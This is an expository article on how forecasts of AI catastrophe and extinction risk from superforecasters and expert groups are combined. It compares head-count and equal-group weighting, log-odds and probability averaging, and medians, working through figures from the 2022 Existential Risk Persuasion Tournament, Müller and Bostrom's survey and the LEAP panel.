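# Weighting forecaster groups equally or counting every respondent in estimates of AI risk

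## How groups of forecasters are merged into one number

Forecast aggregation combines several people's forecasts of an event into a single forecast. Researchers who study the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it heavily, because they can't calculate that risk from past data and usually ask many informed people instead. A study may recruit AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments), and these groups often differ in size and in what they expect. Anyone who wants one number from such a study has to decide how much each group counts.

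Suppose eight people in one group each put the chance of some disaster at 1%, and two people in another group each put it at 10%. The average of all ten answers is 2.8%. Averaging within each group first and then taking the midpoint of the two group averages gives 5.5%, almost twice as high, from the same forecasts.

Call each group a camp. Both calculations are then cases of one formula:

merged estimate = Σ W_g · A_g

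Here A_g is the average forecast in camp g, W_g is the weight on that camp, the sum runs over all camps, and the weights add up to one. n_g is the number of people in camp g, N is the total number of people, and G is the number of camps.

- Head-count weighting sets W_g = n_g/N, so a camp's influence is proportional to its size. In the example this is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.
- Equal-camp weighting sets W_g = 1/G, whatever the sizes. In the example this is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%.

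Each member of a camp carries an equal share of the camp's weight, W_g/n_g. Under head-count weighting, that share is 1/N for everybody. Under equal-camp weighting, it is 1/(G·n_g), which is larger in a small camp. In the example, each of the eight carries 1/16 and each of the two carries 1/4, so one member of the small camp counts as much as four members of the large one. Calling the head-count figure "unweighted" is a little misleading, because both rules assign equal weights, one to people and the other to camps.

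Medical statisticians face the same choice in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) work through an invented trial with three clusters of 10 participants, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 per participant and 3 per cluster. An analyst can calculate the per-cluster average from individual data by weighting each participant by the inverse of their cluster's size, which is the 1/(G·n_g) rule up to a constant. Conversely, *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* expresses the per-participant average as a sum of cluster averages weighted by cluster size.

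On this view the two averages measure different things, and an analyst should decide which to measure before choosing a method. For a hospital programme meant to reduce deaths, Kahan and Li's team would look mainly at the effect on the average participant. For a programme meant to stop doctors prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, they think the effect on the average doctor may also be of interest, because the programme tries to change doctors' habits. In the later consensus *CRT-Estimands Framework* (2026), Kahan, Bretz and colleagues ask trial investigators to state how they weight individuals and clusters, but deliberately do not say which weighting is most appropriate.

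The same arithmetic applies to forecasts, but the interpretation carries over only in part. In a trial, both averages can be correct because patients and hospitals are different populations, each with its own mean. By contrast, ten forecasts of one disaster all estimate the same probability. If the merged number is supposed to estimate that probability too, at most one of 2.8% and 5.5% is right. If it is only supposed to summarise what the respondents think, both are fair summaries, one of the people and one of the camps. Researchers who publish a merged figure need to say which purpose it serves, because an argument for a set of weights may apply to one purpose but not the other.

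### Probabilities, log odds and medians

The averages so far have used plain probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) presents that method alongside a common alternative, which is to average the forecasts as log odds. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so a probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 10% about −2.20, and 1% about −4.60. To merge forecasts this way, one converts each to log odds, takes the weighted average, and converts the result back into a probability.

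In the eight-and-two example, head-count weighting gives 0.8 × (−4.60) + 0.2 × (−2.20) = −4.12, which is a probability of 1.6%. Equal-camp weighting gives −3.40, or 3.2%. Switching from head-count to equal-camp weighting doubles the estimate, much as before.

Neyman's main reason for averaging log odds is that they measure evidence. When a person updates on new information by Bayes' rule, the information adds an amount to their log odds that depends only on how strongly it favours the event. If all the forecasters began from the same probability, the average of their log odds is what a forecaster with evidence of average strength would believe.

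The other reason is that differences between very low forecasts barely change a plain average. If the eight people in the example said 0.01% instead of 1%, the equal-camp average of probabilities would fall only from 5.5% to 5.0%, while the equal-camp average of log odds would fall from 3.2% to 0.33%. How useful that sensitivity is depends on how far one trusts people to tell one chance in a hundred from one in ten thousand. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that researchers have long known that judgements of tiny probabilities are unstable. A forecast of exactly 0% also has no finite log odds, so an analyst has to drop it or replace it with a small number.

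The choice of scale changes the example's result about as much as the choice of weights does, so published figures that differ in both can easily mislead. Someone comparing a head-count average of probabilities (2.8%) with an equal-camp average of log odds (3.2%) would wrongly conclude that weights hardly matter. Isolating the effect of the weights requires holding the rest of the formula fixed.

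To find a weighted median, the forecasts are sorted from lowest to highest and their weights are added in that order. The median is the forecast at which the running total passes one half. If the total lands on exactly one half, a common convention is to take the midpoint between that forecast and the next one up. When every respondent has the same weight, this is the ordinary median. For the ten people in the example it is 1%, and it would stay at 1% if the two worried forecasters went from 10% to 90%.

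With averages one can work in stages: average each camp, weight the camp averages by size, and the result is exactly the average of everybody. Medians lack this property, because a camp's median keeps nothing about the camp except its middle. Some spread in the forecasts makes the difference visible. Let the eight say 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1.8% and 2%, and let the two say 4% and 16%, which leaves each camp's mean and median where they were. Three reasonable procedures now give three answers:

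- The median of all ten respondents is 1%.
- The weighted median, with 1/16 on each of the eight and 1/4 on each of the two, is 3%.
- The median of the two camp medians is 5.5%.

The 3% depends entirely on two people, the most worried member of the large camp (2%) and the least worried member of the small one (4%). The same thing happens whenever two equally weighted camps do not overlap. The 5.5% is the mean of the two camp medians, since the median of two numbers is their mean. With three camps, the median of camp medians is the middle camp's median, and the outer two could change a lot without affecting it.

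Medians remain popular partly because a few extreme answers have little effect on them. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also observe that a simple median performs quite well across many settings, despite a large literature on more sophisticated methods. Their panel, LEAP, is a repeated survey on the future of AI. They report medians for most questions but use averages when respondents divide 100% among several scenarios, so that the totals still add up to 100%. They also give equal weight to four categories of expert (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists), so their single "expert" figure already weights groups equally.

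### When the weights matter

For two camps the effect of the choice fits in one line. If s is the first camp's share of all respondents, then

equal-camp estimate − head-count estimate = (½ − s) × (A_1 − A_2)

In the example, the difference is (0.5 − 0.8) × (1% − 10%), or 2.7 percentage points. It is zero if the camps are the same size or their averages agree. It grows as the camps' sizes or averages move further apart, and it is at most half the gap between the averages.

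With three or more camps, the gap between the two averages can also vanish because differences cancel out, if the large camps are on average neither more nor less worried than the small ones. The gap is zero exactly when camp size and camp average have zero covariance. Trial statisticians call the opposite case "informative cluster size", meaning that a cluster's size carries information about the outcomes in it. Kahan and colleagues note that in this case, more variation in size generally means a wider gap.

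The same line holds for log odds, with A_1 and A_2 as average log odds, but a given gap in log odds affects the final probability very differently. In the version where eight people say 0.01% and two say 10%, switching from head-count to equal-camp weighting raises the estimate from 2.0% to 5.0% when probabilities are averaged, a factor of 2.5. When log odds are averaged, the same switch raises it from 0.04% to 0.33%, a factor of about eight. An analyst might average log odds to give the very low forecasts more influence, but this also makes the result more sensitive to the weights when the camps differ by orders of magnitude.

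If the camps are the same size, the weighted median equals the ordinary median, but the median of the camp medians can differ from both. If every camp has the same median, all three are equal.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

The two groups that come up most often in this debate are selected for studies in different ways. Most superforecasters earned the label in a tournament on geopolitical questions that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored in the 2010s. According to Murphy and colleagues, a person qualifies by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of that tournament, or by having a very accurate record on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that the top performers stayed accurate across hundreds of questions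 and did not slip back toward the average in either of two consecutive years, which suggests that the label reflects more than luck. Nearly all of that record concerns near-term events.

A domain expert is a participant whom the organisers choose for knowledge of AI. For LEAP, Murphy's team approached highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, technical staff at leading AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, to reach the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. The team chose them for their standing and knowledge, without checking whether their past predictions had come true.

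The best-known study to bring superforecasters and domain experts together on catastrophic risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes the two as groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future", and reports that they were further apart on AI than on any other risk.

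The reasoning behind the mixture is clearest in the plan that Karger and colleagues published a few months before the tournament. They start from the premise that no one knows who will be good at forecasting existential risks. They expected superforecasters to predict more accurately than specialists. They suspected that specialists would be better at working out which early events would signal a coming disaster, but would also too often predict what their own theories implied and be slow to notice when events went another way. They gave even odds that mixed teams would beat teams of one kind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the organisers report that superforecasters and specialists scored almost the same on the XPT questions resolved so far.

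Recruiting both groups also has a statistical benefit. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in their review of the field in *Forecasting*, write that combined forecasts are more valuable when their errors are not highly correlated. People with different training and reading habits are less likely to share the same mistakes. This does not settle how much weight each group should get.

There are four broad ways to handle estimates from different groups of forecasters. The first gives each group equal weight, whatever its size. The second gives each person equal weight, so a group's weight is proportional to its size. The third falls between these, with weight rising more slowly than group size, depending on how far a group's members share the same errors. The fourth publishes the groups' estimates side by side without merging them.

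## What the two weightings give in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions over the same few months, so differences in wording or date do not explain the gap between their forecasts. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts: 32 in AI, 15 in general existential risk, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reverses the two totals, but she also counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so there cannot have been only 80.

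Participants first made forecasts on their own. The organisers then put them into online groups with others of their own type, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which also reports that the tournament had 59 questions and typically took people dozens of hours. Superforecasters and experts later met in mixed teams. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

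Two of the questions concern disaster caused by AI. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Extinction" means that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. For each, forecasters gave the probability that it would happen by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

### Merging the two camps

According to Hadshar's figures, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Eighty-eight superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered, so counting every respondent equally gives superforecasters 75.2% of the total weight (88/117) and AI experts 24.8%. Weighting the two groups equally gives each 50%.

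As an illustration, let each camp's median stand in for the whole camp. The log odds of 0.38% are −5.57 and those of 3% are −3.48. Head-count weighting gives

0.752 × (−5.57) + 0.248 × (−3.48) = −5.05,

which is a probability of 0.64%. The midpoint of the two log odds is −4.52, or 1.07%. Averaging plain probabilities instead gives 1.03% by head count and 1.69% with equal camps. On either scale, equal-camp weighting raises the estimate by a factor of between 1.6 and 1.7.

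The table repeats the calculation for all six questions. Thirty AI experts answered the catastrophe questions, which changes the head-count weights only slightly.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Log odds, head count | Log odds, equal camps | Probabilities, head count | Probabilities, equal camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.00037% | 0.0014% | 0.0050% | 0.010% |
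| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.073% | 0.18% | 0.30% | 0.57% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 0.64% | 1.07% | 1.03% | 1.69% |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.025% | 0.059% | 0.096% | 0.18% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 3.4% | 5.2% | 4.6% | 7.1% |

The weights have their largest relative effect on extinction by 2030, where the log-odds estimate rises by a factor of 3.8, and their smallest on catastrophe by 2100, where it rises by about half. The absolute effect is smallest for extinction by 2030, where the estimate rises from about 4 in a million to 14 in a million, and largest for catastrophe by 2100, where it rises by 1.8 percentage points. The absolute change matters when multiplying a probability by the number of lives at stake, and the relative change matters when comparing AI with another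 threat this decade, such as an asteroid.

The choice of scale also affects the estimates, and for the near-term questions it affects them more than the weights do. When every respondent counts equally, switching from log odds to probabilities multiplies the 2030 extinction estimate by more than 13. The same switch multiplies the 2100 estimate by 1.6, about as much as changing the weights does.

### Why the 2030 estimate moves most

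On the log scale, the effect of the weights grows with the distance between the camps. If r is the ratio of the AI experts' odds to the superforecasters' odds, and s is the superforecasters' share of respondents, then

equal-camp odds ÷ head-count odds = r^(s − ½)

In this tournament, s − ½ is 0.252, so switching to equal group weights multiplies the merged odds by roughly the fourth root of r. The AI experts' odds of extinction by 2100 are about 8 times the superforecasters', so the switch multiplies the merged odds by about 1.7. For extinction by 2030, the experts' odds are 200 times as high, and the switch multiplies the merged odds by about 3.8. This effect has no upper limit. If the groups' odds differed by a factor of a million, the two weightings would give merged odds that differ by a factor of about 32.

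With plain probabilities, by contrast, the superforecasters' forecast adds almost nothing to the average under either rule once it is close to zero. The average is then roughly the AI experts' forecast times their weight, which rises from 24.8% when every respondent counts equally to 50% when the two groups are weighted equally. Equal group weighting can therefore raise the estimate by a factor of at most 50/24.8, or 2.02. The 2030 extinction figures rise by almost that much.

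That limit depends only on the weights, so it also holds for the camps' true average forecasts. The individual table entries are less reliable, because a few extreme answers can pull a camp's average far from its median.

A weighted median of the individual forecasts avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, the public code and data behind the tournament report, includes these forecasts in anonymised form, along with each expert's specialty. For extinction by 2100, the equal-camp median weights each superforecaster at 1/176 and each AI expert at 1/58.

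Both weighted medians must lie between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' median of 3%. At most about half of the AI experts gave answers below any point in that range, so for half of all respondents to fall below the head-count median, it must lie between the 50th and about the 66th percentile of the superforecasters' answers. The equal-camp median is the point where the percentage of superforecasters below it and the percentage of AI experts below it add up to 100. For instance, if 70% of superforecasters and 30% of AI experts gave answers below 1%, the equal-camp median would be about 1%.

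### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

Forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament's AI forecasts therefore predate the systems that have since shaped most discussion of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that participants had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it the most.

There is a little evidence on whether the participants would answer differently now. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the institute asked a few forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most kept their estimates. It also reports that the estimate for an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, rose from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and the following year. Metaculus forecasters are a different group from the tournament's participants, and a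 few repeat interviews are weak evidence about all 88 superforecasters.

Nobody appears to have asked both camps the extinction question again. In the closest repeat, a survey of the LEAP panel in May and June 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered a question about an AI-caused catastrophe worded almost the same as the tournament's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, compared with 0.35%, 5% and 12% for the tournament's AI experts. The institute recruited LEAP's experts separately and from a wider range of fields, so the difference doesn't show that experts changed their minds.

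The Forecasting Research Institute's report on that survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives only the experts' medians for the catastrophe question, so the two-camp calculation can't be repeated for 2026. It does give both camps' medians for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters thought this more likely than the experts did, with a median of 70% against 62%. If each camp is represented by its median, any weighting gives an estimate between those two figures, so the choice of weights can change the estimate by at most eight percentage points. The choice matters much more for the extreme outcomes, where the two camps disagree widely.

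An earlier follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, also can't show what a typical member of either camp believes, because the institute chose its 22 participants for their disagreement about AI. It asked them about existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

### Which members of each camp count

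So far the membership of the camps has stayed fixed, but small changes in membership can move the merged number as much as the weights do. The tournament provides two natural tests of this.

In the months after the tournament, the organisers sent participants a further survey. Hadshar reports the original tournament forecasts of those who replied, which leaves out ten superforecasters and eight AI experts. Without them, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 drops from 0.38% to 0.225%, and the AI experts' from 3% to 2%. Averaging log odds now gives 0.36% if every respondent counts equally and 0.67% if the two groups are weighted equally. Losing 18 people therefore almost halves the estimate that counts every respondent, which was 0.64% in the full sample. That earlier figure is close to what equal group weights give in the smaller sample.

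The follow-up survey also asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour across the board, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. Merging the forecasts in log-odds gives 1.5% if every respondent counts equally and 2.5% if the two groups do. Both estimates are about four times those from the same respondents' unconditional forecasts, but the ratio between them falls only from 1.9 to 1.6. Much of the relative difference between the weightings would therefore remain even if such AI were certain to arrive by 2070.

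The second test draws on how the organisers scored long-range forecasts. They could not wait until 2100 to check forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate predictors scored highest. Hadshar gives medians for the top fifth of each group by this measure. For extinction by 2100, the median is 0.088% among the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among the 5 AI experts.

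Merging the two top fifths on the log scale gives 0.11% by head count and 0.15% with the camps weighted equally. The choice of weights changes the estimate by only about 30% here, because the top fifths are much closer together than the full camps. But the equally weighted estimate is about a seventh of the one for the full camps, so restricting the pool to the top fifths affects the result far more than the choice of weights within it.

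The case for restricting the sample is that people who understand others' views well may also be better forecasters. Hadshar cites some evidence that people with higher reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-range questions, but warns that nobody knows whether this holds over decades. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scores came from predicting one another, which could just reflect a small community whose members talk to each other a lot. With five AI experts in the restricted sample, their median is also just the middle expert's answer.

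### Letting in the other experts

The calculations above leave out experts who do not specialise in AI, although they also answered the AI questions. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) pools all 163 forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. Subtracting the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts leaves 46 other experts, who make up 28% of respondents. Including them lowers the superforecasters' share from 75% to 54% and the AI experts' share to 18%.

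Grilo converts each forecast into a constant yearly risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. The median is 0.0129% a year. Because the conversion keeps forecasts in the same order, this median can be converted back to a total risk over the period of 1 − (1 − 0.000129)^78, or 1.0%. It is calculated directly from individual answers, with each included forecast counted once. Grilo leaves out seven forecasts of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters, arguing that nobody can be infinitely sure of survival. Including them would move the median down three or four places in the ranking, which would leave its value unchanged if several people had answered exactly 1%.

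His other averages reflect the spread of individual forecasts, which the camp medians leave out. The mean yearly risk is 0.120%, about 22 times the log-odds average of 0.0055%. Over the whole period, the log-odds figure corresponds to a risk of roughly 0.4%, and the mean to at most 8.9%. The gap was much smaller in the stand-in calculation for superforecasters and AI experts, which gave 0.64% by log odds and 1.03% by the mean. It is wider here because the individual answers include some extremely low forecasts, which pull the log-odds average down, and some high ones, which pull the mean up. No change of weights in the table above has nearly as large an effect.

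How the larger pool affects the choice between counting every respondent and weighting groups equally depends on how the analyst sorts the 46 added respondents into groups.

If they join the AI experts in a single expert camp of 75, the two camps are nearly the same size and the two weightings nearly agree. When probabilities are averaged, equal-camp weighting can raise the estimate by at most 9%, whatever the camps' averages are. The median hardly moves either. Equal-camp weighting raises each expert's weight from 1/163 to 1/150 and lowers each superforecaster's to 1/176, which can shift the median by no more than seven places in the ranking.

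The choice of weighting also makes little difference to the estimate for extinction from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline medians for extinction by 2100 are 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. If each median stands for everyone in its group, averaging log odds gives 2.4% when all 89 superforecasters and 80 experts are weighted equally, and 2.5% when the two groups are. The results are close despite the sixfold disagreement because the groups are similar in size.

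The tournament report sorts participants into four groups for the AI questions: superforecasters, AI experts, general existential-risk experts and other experts. Weighting the four groups equally cuts the superforecasters' weight to 25%, less than half their share of respondents. Each of the 15 general existential-risk experts then counts for 1/60 of the total, nearly six times as much as each of the 88 superforecasters, who count for 1/352.

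The combined estimate then depends heavily on the two added groups. If both had the same median as the AI experts, 3%, weighting the four groups equally would give 1.8% when averaging log odds and 2.3% when averaging probabilities. If both agreed with the superforecasters, the results would be 0.64% and 1.04%. Under head-count weighting, the same two assumptions give log-odds estimates of 0.99% and 0.55%. This range is narrower because the 46 people in the added groups have 28% of the weight instead of half.

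| Pool and rule | Superforecasters' weight | Log-odds estimate if the other experts match the AI experts | Log-odds estimate if they match the superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 163, head count | 54% | 0.99% | 0.55% |
| All 163, four equal camps | 25% | 1.8% | 0.64% |

A median of the four camp medians would be no help, because it ignores how extreme the lowest and highest camps are.

There are reasons both to divide the experts by field and to keep them as one group. People who study existential risk in general have usually thought about extinction from AI, and grouping them with climate scientists hides a real difference in knowledge. But dividing the experts by field while keeping the superforecasters as one group gives the experts three times the superforecasters' weight, only because the organisers recorded specialties for the experts and not for the superforecasters. The public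 data also list some experts under more than one specialty, so an analyst who wants separate groups has to assign each of these experts to one group or split their weight.

An analyst who weights by head count doesn't have to decide how many camps there are, but still has to decide who belongs in the pool, such as whether to count nine climate experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI. Including all 46 non-AI experts lowers the superforecasters' weight by 21 percentage points, almost as much as the 25-point shift from head counts to equal camps in the original two-camp comparison.

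## What the two weightings give in surveys that combine several expert groups

In the 2022 tournament, counting every respondent gave more weight to the less worried group, because superforecasters outnumbered AI experts three to one. It gave more weight to the more worried group in an earlier survey of AI researchers, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They sent a short questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, and their overall figures count all 170 responses equally.

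| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 25% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 42% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 17% |

The groups differ in outlook as well as size. Müller and Bostrom describe people at the philosophy conference as often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Those at the general-intelligence conferences mostly did technical work and were committed to building machines with general abilities. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers. The most-cited authors were older and more senior than the average academic.

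### Superintelligence within 30 years

One question asked respondents to assume that machines will at some point carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to give the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that point. The median of all respondents was 75%. The group medians were 90% for the general-intelligence conferences, 60% for the philosophy conference, 55% for the Greek association and 50% for the most-cited authors.

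The plain average of those four medians is 63.75%, about 11 points below the published figure. It would be wrong to put the whole drop down to equal weighting, though, because the calculation also replaces a median of individuals with an average of group medians. Weighting the same four medians by group size separates the two changes:

(43 × 60% + 72 × 90% + 26 × 55% + 29 × 50%) ÷ 170 = 70.2%

Moving from the median to an average therefore accounts for 4.8 points of the drop, and changing the weights accounts for 6.5. If one averages log odds instead, weighting the camps equally lowers the estimate from 74.3% to 66.8%.

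Nearly all of the effect comes from one group, the general-intelligence conferences, whose weight falls from 42% to 25% under equal weighting. The other three groups' medians average 55.7% weighted by size and 55% weighted equally.

A weighted median of the individual answers would be a cleaner comparison, but the group medians show only that it lies between 50% and 75%. It can't be higher than 75% because equal weighting reduces the influence of the largest group, which is the only one with a median above 75%.

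Müller and Bostrom also report a mean of 62% across all respondents, which is well below the median because some people gave very low answers. Equal weighting lowers the estimate, but comparing this mean with the 63.75% above would wrongly suggest that it raises the estimate slightly.

The choice of statistic affects the estimated date of human-level machines more than the weighting does. Across all respondents, the median year by which such machines would have a 50% chance of existing was 2040. The group medians were 2040 for the general-intelligence conferences, 2048 for the philosophy conference and 2050 for the other two groups. The average of these medians is 2045 when groups are weighted by size and 2047 when they are weighted equally.

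### How likely is an extremely bad outcome?

Respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". For this question, Müller and Bostrom give each group's mean instead of its median, so the last two columns below differ only in how they weight the groups.

| Mean probability | Philosophy conference | General-intelligence conferences | Greek association | Most-cited authors | Head count | Equal camps |
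|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% | 17.0% | 14.0% |
| Bad or extremely bad | 35% | 36% | 19% | 21% | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| Extremely good | 17% | 28% | 31% | 20% | 24.3% | 24.0% |

Weighting the groups equally lowers the probability of an extremely bad outcome by about a sixth. It also lowers the combined probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome to 27.8%, which is closer to one in four than to the roughly one in three reported in the paper's abstract. The probability of an extremely good outcome hardly changes, because the largest and smallest groups both gave it above-average probabilities and there is almost no relation between a group's size and its answer.

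The paper's overall figure for "extremely bad" is 18%, one percentage point more than its group means imply. Rounding can only just explain the difference. The results page on PT-AI, the philosophy conference's website, gives 19%, but its figures for the five outcomes add up to 110%, so the paper is the safer source.

How an analyst divides respondents into camps matters as much as whether the camps get equal weight. Müller and Bostrom note that the two "theoretical" groups (the philosophy and general-intelligence conferences) were more pessimistic than the two "technical" ones. Weighting these two pairs equally gives 14.4%, close to the four-camp result. An analyst might reasonably think the real division is between people committed to building general AI and everybody else. Weighting those two camps equally gives 17.9%, which is higher than the head-count result because the general-intelligence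 group's weight rises from 42% to 50%.

### Which heads to count

The more worried a group was, the larger the share of its members who replied. Response rates were 10%, 29%, 49% and 65%, and the corresponding mean probabilities of an extremely bad outcome were 6%, 8%, 18% and 24%. With four groups this could be a coincidence, but an obvious explanation for part of it is that conference attendees knew who was asking, because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences. The two assume that most of the Greek researchers and most-cited authors didn't know them.

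Because of these response rates, counting every respondent equally gives some groups more weight than their share of the people invited. Weighting each group by the number of people invited instead gives the Greek association 46% of the weight and the general-intelligence conferences 20%. The probability of an extremely bad outcome is then 11.9%, and the average of the medians for superintelligence within 30 years is 62.0%, both lower than when the camps are weighted equally. Someone who thinks every expert should count equally could defend either 17% or 12%, depending on whether "every expert" means everyone who answered or everyone invited.

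On the second reading, 26 Greek researchers have to stand in for 250, and nobody knows how typical they were. Müller and Bostrom could reach the association only through its mailing list, so they couldn't tell who had ignored the request. They followed up with 28 non-respondents from the philosophy conference and the most-cited list and got three answers. These gave no support to the worry that non-respondents expected human-level machines later, but three answers can't settle much. A refusal from Hubert Dreyfus is more informative. Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". A survey about advanced AI will tend to lose people who hold that view, and reweighting the remaining respondents can't make up for their absence.

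The total of 170 is a count of group memberships. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom sent them one questionnaire but counted their response once in each group, so a few people may have two votes in the head count. Weighting the groups equally can enlarge this advantage. Someone who attended a general-intelligence conference and was also among the most-cited authors would carry 1/288 + 1/116 of the total weight, or about 1/83, which is three and a half times the weight of someone who only attended the conference. Müller and Bostrom don't report how many people this affects. An analyst with the individual records could assign each person to one group or split their vote between groups.

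Müller and Bostrom say they aimed to gauge perceptions rather than obtain well-founded predictions. For that purpose, counting every respondent gives a fair description of the responses they received. It is much less clear that it describes the opinion of AI researchers in general, given how the four groups were chosen and how unevenly they replied.

### How LEAP forms its "median expert"

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, deals with some of these problems by defining the population first. Murphy and colleagues drew up lists of experts, invited them, and weighted the replies so that the makeup of the sample resembled that of the original lists. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

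If every respondent counted equally, policy researchers would have 35% of the expert weight and economists 20%. Murphy's team instead weights the four categories equally, so one economist counts as much as 1.75 policy researchers before any other adjustment. Weighting by the original lists would give policy researchers 21% and industry staff 32%.

The team then adjusts for age, gender, continent, education, experience, employment at a leading AI company, and ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to direct resources towards improving the world. The method, called raking, changes respondents' weights to match the target for one characteristic, then the next, and repeats the cycle until the weighted sample is close to all the targets. The "median expert" is the resulting weighted median, so it neither counts every respondent equally nor simply gives each camp equal weight.

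The adjustment for ties to effective altruism may matter more for forecasts of catastrophe than the equal categories do. Murphy and colleagues include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk among people with such ties. This group made up 28% of the first wave's respondents, against 14% of those invited, and raking cut its weight to 12%. That cut would lower an average forecast by 0.16 times the amount by which the group's mean exceeds everyone else's. If the group's mean were 20 percentage points higher, the average would fall by 3.2 points.

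Reweighting made little difference on the questions in the first three waves. Across the expert questions in each wave, the median effect of all the reweighting was zero, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. The four kinds of expert also gave similar answers. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them were statistically significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce, although the groups are small enough that moderate differences could go undetected. But these questions were about the progress, adoption and effects of AI, such as its use at work or in drug discovery, so they are weak evidence that the weights would matter as little for the risk of extinction.

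### Superforecasters and experts in 2026

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters. Merging the two groups by head count would give the superforecasters 15% of the weight and the 339 experts the rest. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters would get 75%. The difference reflects only how many people of each kind the organisers recruited.

The mix of respondents can have a large effect on the estimate when every respondent is counted. The tournament's two groups gave median forecasts of 0.38% and 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. Averaging these on the log scale, with each group weighted by its share of respondents, gives 0.64% with the tournament's own mix and 2.2% with LEAP's. Weighting the groups equally gives 1.07% in both cases. For the same forecasts, equal weighting raises the estimate with the tournament's mix and roughly halves it with LEAP's.

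The mix of respondents doesn't matter when the two groups agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

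| Average probability | Experts | Superforecasters | Head count | Equal camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 8 | 35% | 34% | 34.8% | 34.5% |
| Level 9 | 24% | 23% | 23.8% | 23.5% |
| Level 10 | 11% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 9.8% |

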